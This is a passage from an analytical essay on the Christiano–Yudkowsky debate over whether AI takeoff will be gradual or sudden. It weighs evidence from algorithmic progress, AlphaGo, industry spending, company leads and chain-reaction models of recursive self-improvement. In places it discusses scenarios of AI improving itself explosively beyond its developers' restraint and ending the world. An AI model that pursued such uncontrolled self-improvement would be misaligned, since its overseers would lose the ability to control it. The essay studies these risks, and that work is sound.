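| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% | 4.2 years |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% | 0.9 years |
| Other innovations they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% | 0.7 years |

They conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. This counts against Christiano's claim that AI has depended little on key insights. But the extrapolation is a long one. Their largest network had 29 million adjustable numbers, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. They compared the transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, and they accept that better tuning might narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than their estimates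 allow. (They credit *Algorithmic progress in language models* with a figure of 60-fold rather than seven, so the published estimates are hard to reconcile.)

Christiano's comparison with continued scaling holds up moderately well. A sevenfold gain equals about 1.4 years of growth in computing budgets, and a 77-fold gain about three years. Both are tiny beside the jump AI Impacts found for nuclear weapons, which equalled thousands of years of progress. But three years is not negligible in a dispute about whether the world will get four years' notice. The transformer has certainly mattered economically, and it comes close to the kind of insight the essay's reader was looking for. It changed how quickly the computing needed for training rises with scale and, on the higher estimate, cut the amount needed for models of the usual size almost a hundredfold.

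The innovation's advantage grew with the amount of compute used, so it did not produce a sudden takeoff. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation like this can look modest in a small experiment, so researchers may not recognise it until somebody runs a large one. A field can therefore depend heavily on one insight and still advance gradually, as long as its computing budgets grow gradually.

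Since the transformer was introduced, most of the improvement in the best models has come from scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The top model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold during the period, whereas innovations shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score only 7.5-fold. Nearly all the models were transformers, so the study cannot measure the transformer's own contribution, which may have been large.

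Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" to mean techniques that one company has and others lack, which is close to what Yudkowsky says about DeepMind and AlphaFold 2. They find that such techniques exist, and that small developers would need about 60 times more compute to match what one developer gets from its own. But the techniques matter mainly for building small, efficient models and contribute little at the frontier.

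Neither study covers the most recent changes in how developers train models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. That would make it another substantial innovation, with an effect equal to a little over a year and a half of growth in computing budgets.

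### Would the first universal AI be weak?

Christiano argues that crossing the universality threshold, the point at which an AI can keep learning without limit, will change little at first. He reasons that designers choose which weaknesses their systems have, so if this ability is very valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first universal systems will then appear while AI is still weak in other ways. He is responding to a picture of early AI as a person with a gradually shrinking handicap, in which the AI crosses the threshold and takes off when the handicap disappears.

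A reader restated this as a claim about trade-offs, and Christiano confirmed that it was his position. At any given time, designers can achieve some range of combinations of universality, speed and other qualities, giving up some of one to get more of another, and the best achievable combinations improve gradually. This assumes that designers can get universality by giving up something else. If no sacrifice of speed or money will produce it until somebody makes a particular discovery, then there is a secret sauce, and Christiano's argument depends on his reasons for thinking one unlikely.

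Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that the first universal AI will be weaker than a human. He mostly expects AGI long before anybody tries to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee's brain. But he thinks Christiano needs to show much more, because a slow takeoff requires a technology broad enough to double the world economy over four years, and it has to be available four years before any technology that could end the world. The first universal AI may not stay weak for long, since Yudkowsky says developers may put a hundred times as much compute into it once the exciting result is out.

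Suppose the first universal system takes a year to work out what a person could in a day. If such systems become ten times faster every year, they will match a person after about two and a half years. If instead somebody immediately runs the system on a hundred times as many processors, and its speed rises in proportion, it will be less than four times slower than a person and will catch up in about seven months at the same rate of improvement. Christiano's argument therefore depends on developers already spending so heavily that nobody can suddenly multiply the compute a hundredfold. He expects that, but the universality argument doesn't establish it.

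Yudkowsky also doubts that the first universal AI must be weak in every other respect. When our ancestors began to think deeply, they could not write code as well as Codex, do precise arithmetic, read their own memories or become superhuman at Go after a day of practice. An AI that has only just become universal could have all these abilities, he argues, because gradient descent can master any domain with enough data. He grants that a shallow system without universality might also have a huge economic impact, but he sees no particular reason to expect this and doubts that such a system could get past regulators.

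Christiano also thinks people could already build universal AI if they tried, but don't bother because universality isn't important for performance and the resulting systems would be really slow. He says the argument for this is too complicated for the essay and that his case probably doesn't depend on it.

Computer science has examples of methods that are universal in principle but useless in practice. Leonid Levin's universal search, described in 1973, runs all possible programs, giving more time to the shorter ones. It would eventually solve any solvable problem whose answers a computer can check, but usually not in a reasonable time. Christiano may have had something different in mind.

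Yudkowsky could not see why Christiano made the claim. His best guess was that Christiano thought people expected a hard takeoff because universality would be hard to reach and would arrive suddenly, late in AI development. That guess is probably correct. If developers could cross the threshold today and gain nothing useful, crossing it would not cause a takeoff. But the claim does little to weaken Yudkowsky's own view, because a hopelessly slow method is not the core of generality he has in mind, which has to be efficient enough to fit inside a human skull.

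### Does understanding arrive all at once?

Christiano admits he doesn't yet follow the idea that understanding is discontinuous. As he describes it, an AI might go from understanding very little to understanding basically everything, because everything in the world is connected with everything else.

Yudkowsky replies that his argument is a different one. He infers from human evolution that a core trained on a few narrow tasks can generalise to very different ones. He therefore expects a jump in how many subjects the machinery can handle, though an AI with such a core might still have to study physics for a long time. As an illustration, he imagines a human-like mind as reflection added to parts that chimpanzees already have, including perception, a library of concepts and memories of past events. He says AI might turn out to be simpler.

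Yudkowsky didn't think existing AI had found anything like this core. In 2021 he thought the shallow patterns that gradient descent learns added up only to "a weird pseudo-intelligence" that did not yet generalise much beyond its enormous datasets. Something might exist between this and human generality, but nobody had seen it. If somebody built it, it might be too narrow to double the world economy, or already able to design a better AGI. Another company might also find something deeper during the four years that a slow takeoff requires.

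He then remarks that a whole bunch of things seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. This supports the version of the argument he has just rejected, since GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2 and had no new core. The observation is still fair, as OpenAI reported that GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while the next largest model in the series managed it less than 10% of the time. But that model was 13 times smaller, so the series had a wide gap in size where the ability appeared. The models' general ability to predict text improved smoothly throughout.

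Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in 2022 and called them emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, its score on whole sums jumps from 3% to 59%. A score that gives credit for each digit would show steady improvement.

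This is good evidence against a sudden change inside the models, but the jumps still matter. Many real-world tasks are all or nothing. A program with 99 correct lines and one wrong one may not run at all. Smoothly improving models can therefore become useful for a particular job quite suddenly, though usually at different times for different jobs.

The results of Mertens and colleagues on broad tests are consistent with gradual progress. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, other things being equal. A model that scores 50% would reach 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. However, they assumed a smooth curve of this general shape when they fitted the data, and a sudden gain in one subject would be hard to see in a test that averages over many.

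Small networks do sometimes seem to learn a general solution suddenly. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI described networks that memorised examples of simple arithmetic problems and, after much further training, suddenly learned to solve new ones. When Neel Nanda and colleagues examined such a network the following year, they found that the mechanism for the general solution had developed gradually before the test results improved. If a large model developed a core of generality in this way, ordinary tests might reveal it late and abruptly, but someone who knew what to look for inside the network could have detected it earlier. So far researchers have shown this pattern only for toy problems.

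### What the success of scaling supports

Hanson expected AI to consist of many specialised systems. Yudkowsky says GPT-3 refuted him because one training method produced a system that could do a bit of almost everything. This is a reasonable point against Hanson but a weak one against Christiano, who never claimed that each domain needs its own AI. Christiano predicted that general-purpose models would start as almost useless demonstrations and become continuously more useful as developers scaled them up.

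Later developments mostly support Christiano on this. Developers have made a great deal of progress by enlarging one architecture, the transformer, and improving how they train it, without another discovery on that scale. The transformer itself is the main exception. A forecaster extrapolating from recurrent networks in 2016 would have missed most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and Christiano wrote his essay after the transformer appeared. Nobody knows whether AGI will need another such insight. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future gains may depend more on new architectures than on refinements, and Mertens and colleagues expect the frontier to slow significantly if computing budgets stop growing at their past rate.

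The models' success is harder to count against Yudkowsky, because he had allowed for it. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years and there were still no AGI, he said he would be only mildly surprised. He thought people might have built a lot of neat things with gradient descent wherever they could use self-play or collect massive datasets, without yet finding his core of generality. Because his view fits so many outcomes, none of them supports it much. It does become less plausible as the models spread into work for which no massive dataset exists, since he expected shallow pattern-matching to generalise poorly there.

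*Foom & Doom 1* defends a position much like Yudkowsky's in the age of large language models. It argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered, that the human brain proves one is possible, and that its discovery will suddenly bring a far more powerful kind of AI that needs much less compute. The essay considers an objection it identifies as typical of Christiano, that somebody would already have found a much better approach if one existed. It concedes that breakthroughs in technologies with huge profit potential rarely come many years later than they could have, but points to a few inventions that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases.

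A critic of the essay replied that Christiano's argument also applies to a new kind of AI. The first version would probably work only on a massive computing cluster, and it would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a single gaming processor. This reply again relies on the trade-off between universality and cost, and it depends on developers noticing the new approach while it is still expensive and unimpressive. Developers did notice the transformer early. Google's researchers published it in 2017, when its main achievement was somewhat better machine translation, and GPT-3 followed three years later.

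## Investment, competition and overlooked paths

Developers are more likely to notice a promising approach early if many of them are looking for one. Christiano expects this to happen in AI because so much money is at stake. In the conversations that followed the rebuttal, he based this expectation on the general claims that making valuable technology usually takes a lot of work and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. In a neglected field, one good team can find big improvements that nobody has looked for. As money comes in, people make those improvements, and the remaining ones are smaller or harder to find. A newcomer then has to beat what all the earlier spending has produced.

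Christiano said that improving something is easier when people have spent little on it. As an illustration, suppose that every doubling of a field's total spending brings the same improvement. If the field has spent $10 million, a newcomer who spends $1 billion multiplies the total by 101, or more than six doublings. If the field has already spent $1 trillion, the same $1 billion adds only about one seven-hundredth of a doubling.

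Many small contributions also average out into steady progress, unless a few enormous ones dominate. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the later conversations, argued that past discoveries, including those in computer science, have not been that concentrated. He expected progress to accelerate wildly as AI helped to improve AI, but he saw a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment as a separate and unlikely event.

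One commenter objected that the prediction depends on how people draw the boundaries of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After a sudden takeoff, a defender of Christiano could always say that AI had been crowded but the winning technique had not. Someone, almost certainly Christiano, replied that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one. In an important field, people invest heavily in it well before it overtakes, as they did with solar power, digital computers and early cars. Observers can then watch two curves approach each other and estimate when they will cross. This makes the theory easier to test, since a technique that appeared without warning and immediately beat everything else would count against it wherever people drew the boundaries.

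The commenter also suggested that the causation may run the other way. People crowd into a field when it offers many small, profitable improvements, so a crowd is evidence of how the field is progressing now and much weaker evidence of whether a large discovery lies ahead. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that prices in even a perfectly efficient market don't reflect undiscovered facts about nature. I think these objections are correct but limited in scope. Competition makes it unlikely that developers will neglect an opportunity they know about, but it has less bearing on how powerful an unknown one might be.

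### Building AGI on purpose

Investment could come too late if researchers stumbled on AGI as a side effect of other work. Christiano expects people to see AGI coming, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect researchers to find it by accident either.

Yudkowsky grants only that people develop many of the necessary technologies for other purposes. He thinks that AGI is easier to build deliberately than by accident, and therefore that an explicit AGI project will end the world.

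But he expects that project to produce a research prototype. He thinks turning a prototype into a product takes so long that the best prototypes will be far ahead of anything on sale. The developers would see obvious commercial uses for their breakthrough at about the time that "all hell starts to break loose". Christiano said he didn't really buy the "weird powerful prototype" and thought there should be precedents for it. Yudkowsky offered AlphaFold 2 as one. Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for, and guessed that its value was fairly small. Its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024, so it was clearly important to science, but the prize doesn't measure its economic value when it appeared.

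### Half the money, six months earlier

Under the heading "Train vs. test", Christiano argues that AGI need not arrive suddenly just because a neural network can go from useless to very capable within a single training run. Somebody else could have trained a slightly worse system beforehand. If a developer can raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth someone raising $X/2 six months earlier to train one that could "merely radically transform the world", because they would have made enormous profits for those six months. He argues similarly that someone could have spent less money, earlier, on a fairly large military advantage and used it to take the later developer's property.

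The halving is roughly realistic. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest budget doubles every nine or ten months.

Yudkowsky says the argument makes sense only if one grants several other things:

- Alignment is easy. Developers can control the most powerful AI they are able to build, so the earlier one can safely collect the profits.
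- Self-improvement does not amplify the difference between the two systems.
- The later system has not crossed a threshold beyond which its gains build on one another, as human discoveries did after people invented writing and science.
- The later system does not owe its power to some large piece of general machinery that the earlier one lacks.
- A weaker AI can get past proportionately less bureaucracy and still be useful.
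- In the military case, nobody has a technical lead like the one he thought DeepMind had in 2021.

Alignment matters most to Yudkowsky because he thinks that transforming the world quickly, against bureaucratic resistance, takes a dangerous level of ability. An AI that could do it could also improve itself explosively if its developers let it run for longer, and they would be relying on its willingness to hold back. He thinks sensible developers would not use such a system for profit, but would wait until they could prevent anyone else from ending the world. If that took much longer than six months, or if others had the same technology, somebody less careful would get there first.

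The list is partly too demanding. Investors only need to expect a profit, and they may expect one from a poorly aligned system that behaves well enough to sell. Yudkowsky's point about sensible developers also applies only if they recognise the danger. But he is right that the argument assumes smoothness more than it supports it, because it takes for granted that half the money buys an AI with a comparable effect on the world. He grants that somebody might make a lot of money for six months from, say, a superhuman translator, which would not double world output.

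Six months is also much shorter than the four years in Christiano's economic test. Going back four years means repeating the step eight times, which leaves the developer with 1/256 of the final budget. If the final system costs $100 billion to train, the developer four years earlier has about $390 million, older chips and worse algorithms. For Christiano to be right, an AI built with those resources must already have begun transforming the economy. That might be true, but it doesn't follow from the profit available in the last six months.

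### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky cited this as a broken trend that counted against the basic argument. In the live conversation, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the size of the break.

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to the fact that hardly anyone had been working on computer Go. Zen, one of the best earlier programs, was mostly the work of a single programmer. He said such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from an individual, and that even this one amounted to only a few years of progress. He argued that the same thing could not happen with AGI, because anyone building it would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research.

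Yudkowsky replied that companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared. He said this made no difference because no other team of about 15 people with a corporation's computing power was trying to build that kind of system. Facebook was developing a Go program at the time, but its paper had two authors and the program played like a strong amateur. Both men can cite this example, since it shows how little effort was going into Go and also that a rich company could be working on the right problem without putting much effort into it.

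A week later Christiano worked through the numbers. The table uses Elo ratings from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) and *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), both by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind. A player rated 230 points above an opponent wins about 79% of games. The last column divides each gain by 200 points a year, Christiano's estimate of the earlier rate of progress.

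| Program | Elo rating | Gain over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo on one machine, 2015 | 2,890 | 961 | 5 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | 3,739 | 1,810 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master, early 2017 | 4,858 | 2,929 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 3,256 | 16 |

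Christiano treated the earlier programs as the state of the art in 2012, so about five of the 16 years had actually passed and DeepMind was 11 years ahead of schedule. He attributed at least two of those years to more powerful hardware during games, and noted that ratings from a program's games against versions of itself tend to exaggerate differences between the strongest systems. Even so, his final guess was about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger" than the five he had suggested earlier the same day.

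Christiano took his trend for Go from a report on algorithmic progress that MIRI had published before AlphaGo existed, so it was not drawn up in hindsight. He first measured progress in stones, the handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. Yudkowsky thought Elo was the obvious choice and suspected that somebody had gone looking for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable. The jump did look larger in Elo. It is also easier to fit an event to a trend once one knows which trend to use, and Yudkowsky complained that in the year before AlphaGo he had not heard the field announce that it was about to beat the champions.

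Yudkowsky was right that the trend broke, and Christiano's first estimate of the break's size was too low. The break was still modest compared with the largest in the history of technology. AI Impacts counted a jump as large only if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate.

We can check Christiano's explanation against chess. Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, scored 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs. That is a lead of about 52 Elo points. The best programs had been gaining very roughly 50 points a year over several decades, so the lead equaled about one year of ordinary progress. Essentially the same method had transformed Go, but it made only a small difference in chess, where programmers had already been competing seriously for decades.

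This fits the crowded-field argument well, but the comparison has flaws. Top chess programs draw most of their games, which limits how large a lead can become. Yudkowsky also pointed out that DeepMind wanted simple code that could master several games, not the strongest possible chess program.

### Thielian secrets

On 15 September, Yudkowsky objected to the economic picture as a whole. The investor Peter Thiel argues that innovators need to believe in secrets, meaning discoverable truths that few people yet know. A successful start-up often depends on one. Yudkowsky said that Christiano's essay describes a world in which AGI involves no such secrets.

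In that world, nobody can spend $1 billion on computing for the key path to AGI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Many powerful organisations know which path leads to AGI and how profitable each step will be, and they invest as soon as each opportunity appears. Yudkowsky said that Earth does not work like this, but he had written fiction about a society that does, called dath ilan. Its investors had calculated the value of fast vaccines in advance, so its mRNA factories were ready when a pandemic began.

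Yudkowsky thinks important technology often comes from areas with too little investment to guarantee that several groups are working on the same thing. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane in 1903, while large sums were going into other travelling machines. Likewise, a trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research while the decisive system comes from an odd prototype outside the main effort.

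Christiano had not read Thiel on secrets, but he agreed that the Wrights knew some things that others didn't. He thought so few people were working on flight because early aeroplanes were of little use. By the time aeroplanes mattered, there was an industry building them. Nuclear weapons were his biggest exception, but even there he thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and from a project that took years and cost tens of billions of dollars.

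He also doubted that the path to AGI could be so separate from the rest of AI. A technique that helps with general problem-solving should also help with many existing uses of machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff". If so, developers would find it profitable before it became dangerous. Much of the dispute about secrets therefore depends on the earlier question of whether AGI needs a different kind of method. Many developers are already working on current methods, but a small group might have the right path to itself for a while if those methods don't lead to AGI.

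Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that investors would act in time. In September 2021, share prices were falling because Evergrande, a Chinese property company, was in trouble. He had been reading about its problems for weeks. Financial markets have many more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter, so he asked why investment in AI should be early and smooth if even those markets react late. Christiano replied that the market was down 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky conceded that moves of about 2% were mostly noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. The example was poor, but his earlier cases of Covid and the American mortgage market are harder to dismiss.

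Thiel's own career is also mixed evidence. He has made several extremely successful investments, but Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy observed that many of the companies Thiel invested in had not achieved their grand plans, or had succeeded on a much smaller scale. Believing in secrets may help an investor even if most supposed secrets turn out to be wrong.

Yudkowsky accepted that AGI might not depend on a secret. It might first come from further work on an existing approach that had already made fortunes and drawn dozens of competing companies. He thought it a bit less likely to come from the area attracting the most competition, because in the history he knew, somebody usually had to depart from the popular forecast. He thought everybody would still die in these scenarios. But he objected to treating them as the default, and said that anyone who claimed to know AI would develop this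 way had "some significant explaining to do".

### What companies have spent since 2021

In the live conversation, Christiano estimated that the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected the total to be more like trillions before the most powerful systems arrived. He thought investors would provide most of it in the hope of future profits, but that revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He could imagine such sums only if someone found a hugely profitable use for AI that regulators couldn't stop, as had happened with Bitcoin.

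Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion over the field's entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. Much of the money would then arrive before people had found the easy improvements, as happened on a small scale with Go.

The largest figures now available are for capital spending, which is not what Christiano was counting. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, which companies use to serve customers as well as to do research. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' total at $410 billion in 2025, with about $725 billion planned for 2026. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. The 2026 figure is about 0.6% of world output.

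Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI research. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that pace, one company was spending more in a year than Christiano had estimated for the whole field in 2021. Large technology companies report much bigger research budgets, such as Alphabet's $49 billion in 2024, but don't separate AI from everything else. Adding research spending to capital spending would also count some computers twice, because a laboratory that rents them for experiments counts the rent as research, while their owner counts the purchase as capital spending.

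The four companies plan to increase capital spending by 77% in 2026, which is very fast but far from tenfold. Another increase of the same size would take their spending from several hundred billion dollars to more than $1 trillion in 2027. Research spending would have had to grow far more abruptly to meet Christiano's condition, and the published accounts show no sign that it has.

These figures support Christiano's forecast that people would see AGI coming and invest heavily. Much of the money has gone into data centres and the equipment inside them, which he had said regulators would let companies build. Yudkowsky had expected bureaucracy to be a bigger obstacle to investment on this scale. The figures have much less bearing on his argument about secrets, because he had accepted that companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI without spending it on the system that matters.

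### How closely the leaders follow one another

If the crowded-field argument is right, no company should stay far ahead for long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and rivals did not clearly match it until about a year after the release. OpenAI's lead was shorter with reasoning models. It released the first prominent one in September 2024 without detailing its training method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own method in January 2025. OpenAI's method was perhaps the nearest thing to a Thielian secret in recent AI, and it lasted about four months after the release, though OpenAI had been working on it privately for longer.

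The leaders remain close in 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), it put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at the top with 53 points. By the end of the month, its page for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 listed a score of 58. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for a model that anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so if Yudkowsky is right that the best prototypes will be far ahead of the products, public rankings will not show the most important gap.

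Heavy investment doesn't remove every lead. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was ahead of its competitors in 2021, as Intel had been before it, even though companies were investing billions to catch up. He also asked how Nvidia could sell its chips at ten times their cost if competition worked as Christiano described. Christiano replied that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much while the company sold relatively few chips, and he forecast that rivals would erode it.

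A lead of a few months also gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose a company is always six months behind the leader. If the leader's AI becomes three times as capable every year, by some measure, the follower's AI is 58% as capable. If the leader's AI improves tenfold every year, the follower's is 32% as capable, and if it improves a hundredfold, 10%. Two companies that stay six months apart could therefore start out nearly equal and end up far apart in power as progress speeds up, without either having found a secret.

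## Whether self-improvement starts gradually

A six-month lead would become most valuable if AI took over the work of improving AI. Christiano expects this to happen and thinks it may well end in an explosion, but he argues that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it excels at it. A mediocre self-improver might write part of its successor's code or find a somewhat cheaper way to train it, while people did the rest, so progress would speed up only a little at first and more later.

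In his log with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied, "Oh, come on." He said that even simple, continuous models of self-improvement do not behave this way, and gave a nuclear chain reaction as an example.

### The chain reaction

A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and these can split further nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Yudkowsky pointed to the "very huge gap" in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. After 10,000 generations at 0.999, a single neutron has about 0.00005 descendants on average, so its line has almost certainly died out. At 1.001, it has about 22,000.

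The same could be true of AI. Each improvement an AI makes to itself may help it find others. If each one leads on average to slightly less than one more, the process eventually stops and people have to supply the next idea, but if the average is slightly above one, the process keeps growing without them. An AI that is great at self-improvement might therefore differ very little in design from one that is mediocre at it.

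However, passing the threshold does not by itself make growth fast. After 100 generations, one line has shrunk only to 0.90 and the other has grown only to 1.11. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes about 693 generations, so the speed depends on how long a generation lasts. The first critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, reached a factor of about 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled roughly every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons from splitting uranium emerge seconds late. If all the neutrons had emerged at once, they would have doubled in a second or two at the same factor.

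Nobody knows how long a generation is for AI. It could be the months a company takes to train a new model, or the hour a program takes to rewrite and test part of its own code. At a growth factor of 1.001 per generation, doubling would take nearly 350 years with six-month generations and 29 days with one-hour generations.

The speed also depends on how quickly the factor rises. In the table, developers' ordinary work raises it by 0.01 a month once it passes 1, with no help from the AI.

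| Length of a generation | Time to double after passing 1 | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 13 days | 2 months |
| One day | 2 months | 10 months |
| Six months | 2½ years | 13 years |

These figures are only illustrations, but they range from a fast takeoff to a slow one, with the same threshold in every row. If somebody found Yudkowsky's core of generality and the factor jumped from 0.9 to 2, a system with one-day generations would grow a millionfold in 20 days. His analogy shows that a small change in design could make a large difference, but he needs his other arguments to show that AI will pass quickly through the region around 1.

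A chain reaction also multiplies neutrons before it reaches the threshold. When the factor *k* is below 1, each neutron introduced from outside leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, counting itself. The total is 2 at a factor of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If human ideas correspond to the neutrons from outside, an AI with a factor of 0.5 doubles what people achieve, and one with a factor of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. This is the kind of mediocre self-improvement that Christiano describes. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago used the rising neutron counts to correctly predict which layer of graphite and uranium would make the pile critical.

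People watching AI would need enough time to do the same. At a factor of 0.99, an idea takes more than a hundred generations to produce two thirds of its eventual total. If the factor rose from 0.5 to above 1 within a few generations, hardly any of the warning would appear in time.

Yudkowsky also gave an example from human history, outside such toy models. Over the last 10,000 years, he said, humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI, and 10,000 years is a very short time in evolution. By analogy, he expected AI to be mediocre at self-improvement a month, or possibly an hour, before it is great at it. Treating 10,000 years as a month matches 20 years of AI research with 2.4 million years of evolution, roughly the age of the human genus. A different starting point would give a different answer.

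Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "before" is stronger. He pointed out, as he had with the basic argument, that readers will assume it means five years before, when five days before would also fit.

### Doubling the speed of research

In the live conversation, Christiano said he expected that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. He said it might then take only another six months for AI to double the speed of the whole field again, then three months, and so on.

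If the intervals keep halving, they add up to a finite time:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Research runs at four times its original speed after six months, eight times after nine months and sixteen times after ten and a half. If this pattern continued, research would pass every finite speed before the year is over. A gradual start can therefore still lead to an explosion. Since nothing real becomes infinitely fast, the pattern has to break within a year, perhaps because the AI has to wait for chips, electricity or physical experiments.

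Christiano did not explain why the intervals should halve, but the numbers imply that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. Six months at double speed amount to 12 months of research at the original speed, and so do three months at quadruple speed. That assumption is optimistic if the easier improvements come first. The next table shows what happens if each doubling takes more research than the one before, again starting with an interval of six months.

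| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Intervals in months | Time until the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5, … | 12 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 6, 4.5, 3.4, … | 24 months |
| Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, … | None |
| Three times as much | 6, 9, 13.5, … | None |

Christiano's model therefore has a threshold too. If each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, progress explodes. If it takes more than twice as much, progress falls behind its earlier pace of acceleration, even if AI does all the work. But crossing this threshold wouldn't suddenly start a stalled process, as crossing Yudkowsky's would. People and AI working together are already doing research at twice its usual speed, and at first it continues at about that speed on either side of the threshold.

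Even Christiano's version leaves little time. He also mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months, and if that sequence starts at ordinary human speed, the whole sequence takes two years. That is too short for the four-year doubling in his economic test, so AI would have to start transforming world output before it made much difference to AI research. In Davidson's model, which is also continuous, significantly superhuman AI arrives within a year after AI can do all human jobs, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

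### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano expects a gradual start mainly because of his crossover argument. He thinks AI will overtake people at improving AI when it is roughly as fast at it as they are. Yudkowsky's picture seems to him to require that AI overtake people only once it can double its capability in ten seconds, even though human-driven progress takes about a year to double it. He compares this to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast when it overtook genetic evolution, when the more obvious prediction is that it would take over once it was just as fast.

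Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year and AI's contribution doubles every year. Three years before AI's contribution equals the humans', it is an eighth of a unit and the total is 1.125. At the crossover the total is 2, and three years later it is 9. The total grows by 11% in the first of those six years and by 80% in the last. There is no jump, but Christiano said to expect a "somewhat rapid change in derivative" around the crossover, because the faster-growing part begins to dominate the sum.

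Suppose AI's contribution to improving AI is doubling every ten seconds when it equals the human contribution. A hundred seconds earlier, it was about a thousandth of the human contribution. This scenario is consistent, but it requires an AI that improves itself extremely fast and contributed practically nothing until a couple of minutes before it matched humans. Christiano asked why anyone should expect that.

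The reason could be a threshold. If the factor is below 1, an AI's improvements peter out without human help, and it can't double its capability alone in any amount of time. Just above 1 it can, though perhaps only over centuries. As the factor rises further, the doubling time falls, eventually perhaps to seconds. If the factor rises smoothly, Christiano is right that the doubling time must pass through a year. But it may not stay near a year for long. With one-day generations, a doubling takes about a year at a factor of 1.002 and a week at 1.1, and ordinary progress could raise the factor from 1.002 to 1.1 in less than a year.

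In a later conversation about this, Christiano proposed measuring how good AI is at making further AI progress without human input. He thought AI would get continuously better at this, as at any other task, and that when it took over from people, it would improve on the same timescale as it had under them. Yudkowsky replied that at some sufficiently high level things go "whooosh", as they did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. Their disagreement therefore returns to whether intelligence has such levels.

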